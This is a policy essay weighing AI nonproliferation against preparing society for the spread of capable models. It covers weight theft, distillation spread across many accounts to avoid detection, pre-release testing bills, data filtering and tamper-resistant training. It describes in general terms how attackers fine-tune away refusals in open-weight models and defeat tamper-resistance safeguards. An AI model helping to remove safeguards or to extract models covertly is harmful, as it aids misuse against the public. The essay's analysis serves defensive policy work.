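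How bad this is depends on the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection against terrorists and insiders, which is roughly level 3, and the two leading companies are close to it. They consider protection against a superpower implausible and even harmful. At most American AI companies, they write, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send that talent abroad. Moving the remaining researchers to an isolated site could also alarm rivals enough to provoke the sabotage the strategy is meant to deter.

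Others want much stronger security. A proposal published by IFP, an American think tank, calls for a national sprint towards level 5. Harjas argues that American companies justify racing by saying they need a lead over China, which they could use to work on safety, and that one theft would erase that lead. The effect on everyone else would depend on whether the state that stole the weights kept them secret, and on how soon it would have built a similar model anyway.

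### Extraction through paid access

Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, in which a paying customer trains another model on its answers. The customer can also ask for the steps behind each answer, which are valuable for training. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes capturing this reasoning as part of the purpose of extraction. The customer can discard bad answers before training, for instance by running the programs the model wrote to see if they work.

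Large-scale extraction is hard to spot because the copier can spread it across many accounts. The accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could send in a few weeks. Detection therefore has to rely on patterns across accounts, such as similar questions or shared payment details.

In 2026 the United States responded mostly by detecting distillation attacks and publicising them. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned about Chinese distillation. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets, which together cover the main American developers of closed models. A warning helps companies recognise an attack but does not compel anyone to stop. *US frontier AI companies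 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. It also notes that companies may be able to block direct extraction but have no good defence against a lab that buys other people's saved conversations.

Such purchases show why terms of service are a weak barrier. AI companies' terms commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competitor, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it. A lab that buys conversations from a third party may never have accepted the terms, and a reseller who did accept them may be a shell company with no assets. Even against a known customer, the developer would have to prove that a particular rival model learned from its model's answers, show how much money it lost as a result, and then collect damages, possibly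 in China. Copyright offers little help, because American law protects only work with a human author. Opening accounts under false names may be fraud, but prosecutors still need to reach the people responsible. In practice, the surest penalty is closing the account, which doesn't recover the answers the copier has already saved.

Distillation matters for nonproliferation mostly because some of the companies accused of it publish their models' weights, which terrorists could then download. Refusals give some protection, since a copier cannot collect detailed answers about pathogens if the original model won't give them. But general skill in science and programming still carries over to the new model, and whoever downloads it can train it further on the missing subject.

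### Uranium, weights and chips

Nuclear nonproliferation is an attractive model for governing AI because it has worked fairly well, but its success has depended largely on inspectors being able to measure the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and if someone steals that much, the store is short by the same amount. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. The stolen file can also supply any number of users, while eight kilograms of plutonium makes only about one bomb.

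Klyman and Piliero add that a nuclear power station can run without the processes that produce bomb material, so inspectors can look for those processes. Harmless and dangerous uses of AI can't be separated this way, since a model that helps chemists design medicines might also help someone design a nerve agent. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that nuclear-style verification fails once a capable model runs on its owner's hardware, where no outsider can see how people use it. They propose taxing AI products according to how much the products could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The tax would encourage developers to add safeguards or restrict access before release, but it would not affect a terrorist who already had the model file.

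Hendrycks and colleagues reply that chips are a material that can be counted. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, large data centres are visible from space, and the compute used to train a model correlates closely with its scores on standard tests. Even Klyman and Piliero accept that chips are a finite physical input, and they put the American and Chinese share of the world's supply at more than two-thirds. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) answers that smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, that Chinese firms can learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

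The chip argument is much stronger for training a model than for running one. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Kimi K3's weights fit on 20 common chips, and a customer can rent that many for an afternoon. Inspectors who could reliably find a secret training centre would still miss a theft of 20 chips.

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability also falls over time, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb. Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold efficiency gain for Kimi K3, and three gains of that size would cut the compute needed to about a sixteenth. To keep blocking the same capability, regulators would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, until the rules covered ordinary businesses. Export controls face the same problem.

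AI Frontiers acknowledges that controls can delay competitors from catching up, and the case for nonproliferation requires only a delay. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object that restrictions can make society more fragile by concentrating AI in a few hands. Even if a government accepts that risk, chip controls can only delay new developers.

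## The case for testing models before release

Advocates of testing want every sufficiently capable model tested before release to see whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it is badly aligned. Developers could release a model that passes in any form, including with open weights, but would have to keep one that fails to themselves. Advocates prefer this to chip controls and weight security, which deny a capability to whole groups of people, mostly on a guess about what they would do with it.

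Testing models before release avoids a problem with banning open weights, which would remove thousands of harmless models and leave dangerous closed ones on sale. But testing works only if the tests find the danger and someone has the power to act on the results, and it is unclear whether a very capable open model could ever pass.

### Anthropic's position on open weights

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, since users pay only for the compute.

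Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open release has little to do with this, because the most dangerous model, he writes, may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He worries less, though still seriously, about criminals or terrorists using a model for cyber or biological attacks, and about models with alignment problems. He thinks open weights may well add to these risks, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using open weights would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

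Amodei asks for three measures. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He also wants it to act against industrial-scale distillation. Finally, he wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests should also determine whether open weights make a given model more dangerous and whether its developer can reduce the danger. Amodei doubts the common claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to deploy.

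He adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that "even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

All three measures would suit Anthropic, which sells closed models, competes with Chinese developers and already pays for extensive testing. That is a reason to check the argument, but the point about criminals holds whatever his motives. The demand for global testing also follows from how open weights spread. If one country lets a company publish an untested model, people in every other country can download it.

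The statement does not specify what would count as failing. In an essay the month before, summarised in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Amodei wrote that governments should have releases "blocked or reversed" if models fall short of high safety standards. No government can reverse an open release, so the test has to be right the first time.

### Tiers between open and closed

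A pass-or-fail test is crude for models that some people need and others would abuse. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, propose tiers of access instead. Most models would stay open, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones that are low-risk by a credible standard. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, its developer would let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives health data only to approved projects. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. Developers would not release a model that no tier makes safe. Özcan and colleagues accept that this approach could eventually shut most of the world out of the most capable systems.

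A developer might have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a model meets a defined standard. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods together with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The specialists matter because "biological risk" covers several different things. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports from 2025. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised software for designing proteins and found that it could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen. RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance in biology. Both organisations thought that an attacker would still need a lot of laboratory expertise. A regulator who relied on only one of the reports would test only one kind of software.

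The argument for a common standard is that companies treat similar models very differently. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with biological and similar weapons, and added extra protections. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated the same month, scored higher on a general index of ability and was released with few restrictions. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, general scores are a poor guide to weapons knowledge. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but no outside body was responsible for checking.

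The tier for vetted downloads is the weak one. Meta tried something close to it with LLaMA, and users leaked the weights within a week. Every approved laboratory has to guard the weights as well as the developer does. If 200 laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of leaking their copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 87%. Sandboxes avoid this because the developer keeps the weights, but that makes the model closed, with generous access for researchers.

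### Who tests and who can block

The European Union already imposes binding duties on AI developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models as well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token of text. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so it would exceed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens.

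The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act exempts freely licensed open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of frontier open models therefore have much the same obligations as developers of closed ones. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to people who build on the model, because developers can hardly monitor an open model after release.

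Developers do this testing themselves and do not need the Commission's approval before a release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by running its own evaluations, telling a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fining the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

In early December 2026, the US Congress had three serious AI bills before it and had passed none of them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills differ on how much a developer has to prove and to whom.

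The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan later revised it without him. The July text, described in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, the security of weights and decisions about deployment. Licensed private verifiers would check the developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside a company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, which gives companies a large say in the standards they must meet.

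Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which also relies on independent verifiers, would go further and require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before any deployment, including internal use. It would also include civil penalties, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest, but they see its timetable as its biggest problem because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once.

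| | Who tests | What triggers it | Who can block | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission may also evaluate | Over 10^25 operations in training, or designation | The Commission, usually after release | Same safety duties as closed models once risk is "systemic" |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds (July text) | Commerce Department, by emergency order | No separate rule reported |
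| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Planned release of an advanced model | The regulator, by refusing approval | No separate rule reported |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Internal or external deployment | Secretary of Commerce | No separate rule reported |

Hashim and colleagues mention no special treatment of open weights in any of the three American bills, so their coverage of open weights depends largely on whether each bill counts publishing a file as a release. An earlier Senate bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, explicitly defined deploying a system to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that this earlier bill would have required the Energy Department to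 test every model above a compute threshold before the model could go on the market.

For open-weight models, when the power to block a release can be used matters more than who holds it. An emergency order can shut down a company's online service the same day, but emergency orders and EU recalls do little once the weights are public. A law that requires approval before release, as MONITOR would, can stop an open release, but a law that relies on emergency orders can do so only if a regulator notices the danger before the weights are uploaded.

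Anthropic's own draft bill has a severe form of this problem. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk. A published model may cause harm a year later, after someone has modified it, and a regulator would struggle to call that harm imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had made publicly since June,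 but the draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for blocking models that miss "high standards of safety".

Any of these laws would also need enough qualified testers. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed one proposed testing requirement in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and concluded that it would constrain developers only as far as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI, allowed. The institute thought government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups urged the Senate to require independent audits. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but its voluntary reviews of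 cyber risk reportedly did not cover open models that summer, even though open models cannot be withdrawn after release.

### What an open model would have to show

Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and anyone could download them for 22 days before the American government published its assessment. That assessment, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

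SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI judged it to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in these areas. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, which makes that part of the comparison hard to interpret. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

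The lack of refusals reflects badly on Z.ai, which could at least have protected the version it hosts itself. It matters less for the downloadable version, since anyone with the weights could have trained refusals away. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that safeguards largely failed to impede the institute's tests of recent open models.

A closed model and an open one can have identical abilities and deserve different test results. The closed model can pass despite having a dangerous ability, because its filters, refusals and account checks keep most people from using it. The open model can pass only if it lacks that ability and still lacks it after someone has made a determined effort to add it. Amodei's proposal applies the same procedure to both kinds of model, but an accurate test would fail open models at a lower level of ability than closed ones.

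OpenAI has shown what a suitable test might look like. Before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it simulated an attacker by training its own model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues (2025), who ran the study at OpenAI, found that even this version was less capable than o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" danger level. They also found that it was at most slightly more capable in biology than open models that other companies had already published.

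Comparing a model with existing ones is reasonable, since withholding it achieves little if an equally dangerous model can already be downloaded. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this ties the decision to a changing baseline, and that OpenAI made the decision without outside oversight. If every developer may publish a model 5% more dangerous than the last one, the danger nearly doubles after 14 releases without anyone breaking the rule. The least careful developer also shifts the baseline for everyone else. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

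### Leaving the dangerous material out

If an attacker can train away a model's refusals, a developer may do better to ensure that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. Some models got all the text, while others got a version without documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. To filter the text, a quick search flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a small language model then judged them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than the unfiltered ones and did just as well on unrelated tests.

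The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a web search. Its resistance to further training also has limits. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the original training text, so a well-funded attacker could afford to train on many more, if enough suitable material exists and the attacker can obtain it.

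Other results are mixed. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported that filtering lowered a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing earns 25%, this is a 33% cut in the score above guessing, but it is a modest effect on a model that knew little to begin with. A review by Casper and colleagues, which shares its first two authors with *Deep Ignorance*, cites Wallace's team as finding one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The review concludes that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science. Filtering does not reliably remove narrow topics, and it does little against simple behaviours such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

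Filtering is harder to apply to hacking than to biology. A model needs mostly the same knowledge to attack a network as to defend one, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Removing all of that knowledge would make the model a much worse programming assistant. Filtering therefore looks most promising for biological weapons, where a single failure could also kill the most people.

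Even there, filtering has drawbacks. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed many harmless documents, and legitimate users may want to restore the missing knowledge, as gene-therapy companies might with Evo 2. It is also uncertain how well the method scales. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents the filter misses, or infer dangerous facts from harmless ones.

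### Safeguards that resist further training

Developers can try to remove knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. This often hides the knowledge more than it erases it, and a little further training can bring it back. Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent that. The developer repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model for harm, then adjusts the weights so that the retraining makes little progress and the model keeps its ordinary skills.

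Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) called their version of this TAR and reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile training. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that modest changes to the attack often defeated both. The models had learned to resist roughly the attacks their designers had prepared them for, and a real attacker has no reason to use only those. A regulator should be wary of the same mistake, since a safeguard that survives the official test may fail against a different attack.

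Lee and colleagues (2025) got better results by training a fresh model on the answers of a model that had gone through unlearning. The new model learned the ordinary skills but little of the knowledge that unlearning had hidden. Using distillation as a safety measure in this way requires the developer to repeat much of the training.

Amodei's July statement mentions another possibility, modular training, which Anthropic has worked on with AE Studio, an American software company. He calls the research promising but gives no results. One way to make a model modular is to confine a risky subject to its own set of weights, which the developer can delete before publishing the rest. Shilov and colleagues (2025), some of them at Anthropic, tested this on a small model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology standing in for the risky subject. When some articles were mislabeled, their method removed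 biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology took seven times as many steps of further training as it did with a standard unlearning method.

If this worked on frontier models, a company could train one model, publish it without the risky part and give the complete version to vetted customers. That would provide a technical basis for the tiers that Özcan and colleagues want. But encyclopaedia articles are much easier to label than the practical knowledge behind a weapon, and a small model has few ways to reconstruct what was removed.

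Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that training burdensome. This is still useful, because a defence that costs $100,000 to break would stop most amateurs, though not a state. A regulator could set the requirement as a minimum cost of attack, but nobody has yet agreed how to measure that cost.

### Abilities that appear after the test

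A test measures what a model can do with the tools and methods its testers have at the time, and other people may later find better ones. Özcan and colleagues add that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often fail to detect this.

If testers expect a model to improve after release, one partial answer is to set the limit for open weights below the capability level that worries them. They would have to guess how far below, and a wide margin would prevent the open release of many models that would never become dangerous. Another partial answer is to release models in stages, which Casper and colleagues list among the problems that need more research. The developer first offers the model on its own machines, watches how people use it and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming.

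Z.ai did a short version of this with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it announced in August 2026 and had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At first only selected security partners could use it. Z.ai published the weights after evaluating the model with those partners for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI had needed about three weeks to assess the previous model, so two weeks is probably too short for a thorough outside check, let alone for repairing the flaws the model could find.

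### Developers who do not take the test

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 also somewhat weakens the objection that foreign developers will ignore Western tests. No American law required the delay, so outside pressure or the company's own caution evidently had some influence. But Z.ai chose the evaluators and made the decision itself, and it had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, notes that China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

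A government can still put pressure on companies that want to do business in its territory. EU rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. This gives a Chinese company with European customers a reason to comply. A company that uploads a model for prestige and earns nothing in Europe has much less reason to, and a criminal can download the model in either case.

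Testing in only one country would therefore leave a gap, but it would still help. It would cover the developers that usually reach a dangerous capability first, and the government would learn what to expect from the models that follow. However, if American open models faced strict rules and Chinese ones faced none, companies and researchers might switch to the untested Chinese models. This risk is a reason to make the tests quick and predictable, and to negotiate with China.

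### Who can afford the tests

Testing costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. If a full round costs $5 million, it adds 0.5% to a $1 billion training budget and 10% to a $50 million one. The burden may be greater for open-weight developers, who give their models away and cannot recover the cost from everyone who uses them. A testing requirement could therefore concentrate the industry if only a few rich companies can afford to release models.

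The usual remedy is to exempt smaller developers. Amodei would leave out start-ups and universities, and the FRONTIER Act would apply only above certain levels of compute, revenue and spending. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, argues that this lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

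These thresholds measure a company's size and the resources it uses, which are only rough guides to how dangerous its model is. As training gets cheaper, a dangerous model may eventually come from a company too small for the rules to cover. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the regulator raise the thresholds, which would exempt more companies. The EU's power to designate models below its compute line is a better safeguard, but the Commission can use it only on models it knows about. A trigger based on a model's abilities would catch dangerous models more reliably. To use one, a regulator would need a short, cheap screening test that every developer runs, including the small ones that the thresholds now exempt.

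## The case for accepting diffusion and preparing society

Chip controls, weight security and release tests are meant to stop a dangerous capability from reaching the wrong people. Advocates of resilience expect those people to get it anyway, so they would put more money and attention into protecting hospitals, power grids, software and other likely targets. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, writes that export controls and ethical pledges can't keep up with a technology that is "cheap to copy, easy to repurpose, and spreading at internet speed". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a desktop computer running a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

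Few people who hold this view would drop restrictions altogether. Nouri wants to make AI systems that detect and stop attacks a third pillar of American policy, alongside export controls and safeguards in models. Those who accept diffusion and those who favor nonproliferation disagree mostly about how long a restriction can last and what people should do in the meantime.

### From capability to damage

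In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI, given the capabilities that exist and how far they have spread. They compare it to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to harm into five steps. Controls on models interrupt the first two, and adaptation interrupts the last three. The paper's running example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model for spear phishing, or sending fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient.

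| Step | In the example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes convincing messages | Training the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to it | Staged release, closing abusers' accounts |
| Use | He sends tailored emails to an arms manufacturer's staff | **Avoidance:** hiding staff contact details, credible threats of punishment |
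| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and he gets into secret files | **Defence:** staff training, warnings on suspicious emails, a second person's approval to open sensitive files |
| Impact | He sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | **Remedy:** false documents planted among the real ones, incentives that keep engineers from going to work for that state |

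Small improvements at each step multiply. Suppose criminals run 200 such campaigns a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $20 million. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve their own factor, the total falls by seven-eighths, to $2.5 million. But if cheap AI also lets criminals run ten times as many campaigns, the total rises to $25 million, and society is worse off despite all three improvements.

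Defences also go out of date, so Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle. Society identifies and assesses a risk, looks for possible responses and compares them, carries out the best ones, measures whether they work, and uses the results in the next round. They call the capacity to keep repeating this cycle "resilience", so a country with good defences today but no means of updating them would not count as resilient.

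The first step depends heavily on information from AI developers, because they are often the only ones who know what is coming. Useful information includes notice of large training runs, pre-release test results, statistics on how customers use a model and incident reports. The third step is often the slowest. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI will raise problems faster than institutions can respond. They make no claims about how well their example measures would work, so their framework is a method for finding defences and doesn't show that good enough ones exist.

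### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner shares most of Hendrycks and colleagues' concerns but rejects the conclusion that only lasting nonproliferation can help.

Her reason is that any given ability gets cheaper to reproduce even as the best models get more expensive. A government concerned with who leads the field can watch a few huge computing clusters, but terrorists need only one ability, such as help with making smallpox. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a $1 billion model would cost $1 million to reproduce after six years.

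Toner thinks an AI regime that tried to withhold a fixed ability forever would become more invasive and less effective, since a task that needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to inspecting for nuclear weapons if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

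Toner would instead use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls the adaptation buffer. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, build new security software with the best models, stockpile protective equipment, or invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner isn't an expert in computer security or biosecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

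Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for months, which delays wide availability and which Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people make a biological weapon. Toner suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation would, if pressed, settle for a delay of a year or two and therefore agree with her.

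### Months of exposure

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, defenders need nine months to secure most systems, and an open-weight model can find such flaws after five months. Attackers then have four months in which many systems are still vulnerable. These numbers are invented, and the real lag before open-weight models catch up varies with the capability and how people measure it.

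The table compares two ways to gain two months. It assumes that defenders fix systems at a steady pace from the first day and that attackers get the capability only when the lag ends.

| | Months of exposure | Systems still open when attackers arrive | Average exposure per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 5, repair 9 | 4 | 44% | 27 days |
| Lag 7, repair 9 | 2 | 22% | 7 days |
| Lag 5, repair 7 | 2 | 29% | 9 days |
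| Lag 7, repair 7 | 0 | 0% | 0 days |

On these assumptions, a longer lag is slightly better than faster repair because defenders get two more months of work done before anyone attacks. But the extra lag lasts only if every capable developer holds back, and a single open release or theft would end it. Faster repair doesn't need rivals to cooperate, and it also helps against a hostile state that builds or steals the model early.

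A warning two months ahead is often less useful to defenders than two months of extra lag, because they can't scan software with a model that doesn't exist yet. They could still use the warning to hire staff and replace old equipment.

If people repair most systems but never repair one in ten, neither a longer lag nor faster repairs elsewhere will protect the unrepaired ones.

### One barrier or many

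Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are warier of restriction than Toner. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation. They say that three features make a government intervention extraordinary:

1. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harms that people expect rather than harms that have happened.
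2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations or executive orders.

An intervention can have some or all of these features, and the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan rate chip export controls as modest on this scale and voluntary testing before release as low. Licences for models and limits on open weights would rank much higher. The US government's withdrawal of Mythos in June 2026 seems to have all three features. The Trump administration also barred the release of OpenAI's latest model because it feared cyberattacks, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month, as Lawfare recounts.

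Waiting for a harm to be demonstrated before acting would be reckless for the worst risks, where the first demonstration could be a pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for precaution when the case is strong, but they think governments should first check whether a less restrictive measure would do. They give examples of governments overreaching. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

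Their main practical objection to nonproliferation is that it "relies on a single chokepoint", while resilience spreads defences across society. One discovery that made training much cheaper could give everyone the capability, and a country that had relied on nonproliferation would have few other defences.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several barriers to the spread of AI capabilities, but every one of them has to hold. If each of four routes to a capability independently has a 90% chance of staying closed for a year, the chance that all four stay closed is only about 66%. An attacker who already has the capability may still have to get past several defences in a row. If three defences each independently stop half of all attacks, only one attack in eight gets through.

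That comparison overstates the case for resilience in one respect, because defences have to protect thousands of separate targets, while an attacker can look for a hospital that has none. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect resilience. It requires legislators to find money, agencies to work together and thousands of local bodies to act on what they learn. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at this because it has spent decades adding procedures and opportunities to block decisions. A restriction on AI companies, by contrast, may need only the president's signature, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026)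 adds that a focus on restricting models may draw political attention and money away from upgrading vulnerable infrastructure.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing put the idea of a buffer into practice. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported after a month that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser.

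Repair was much slower in open-source software, which much of the internet depends on and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduced the company's totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) published new ones in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
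|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

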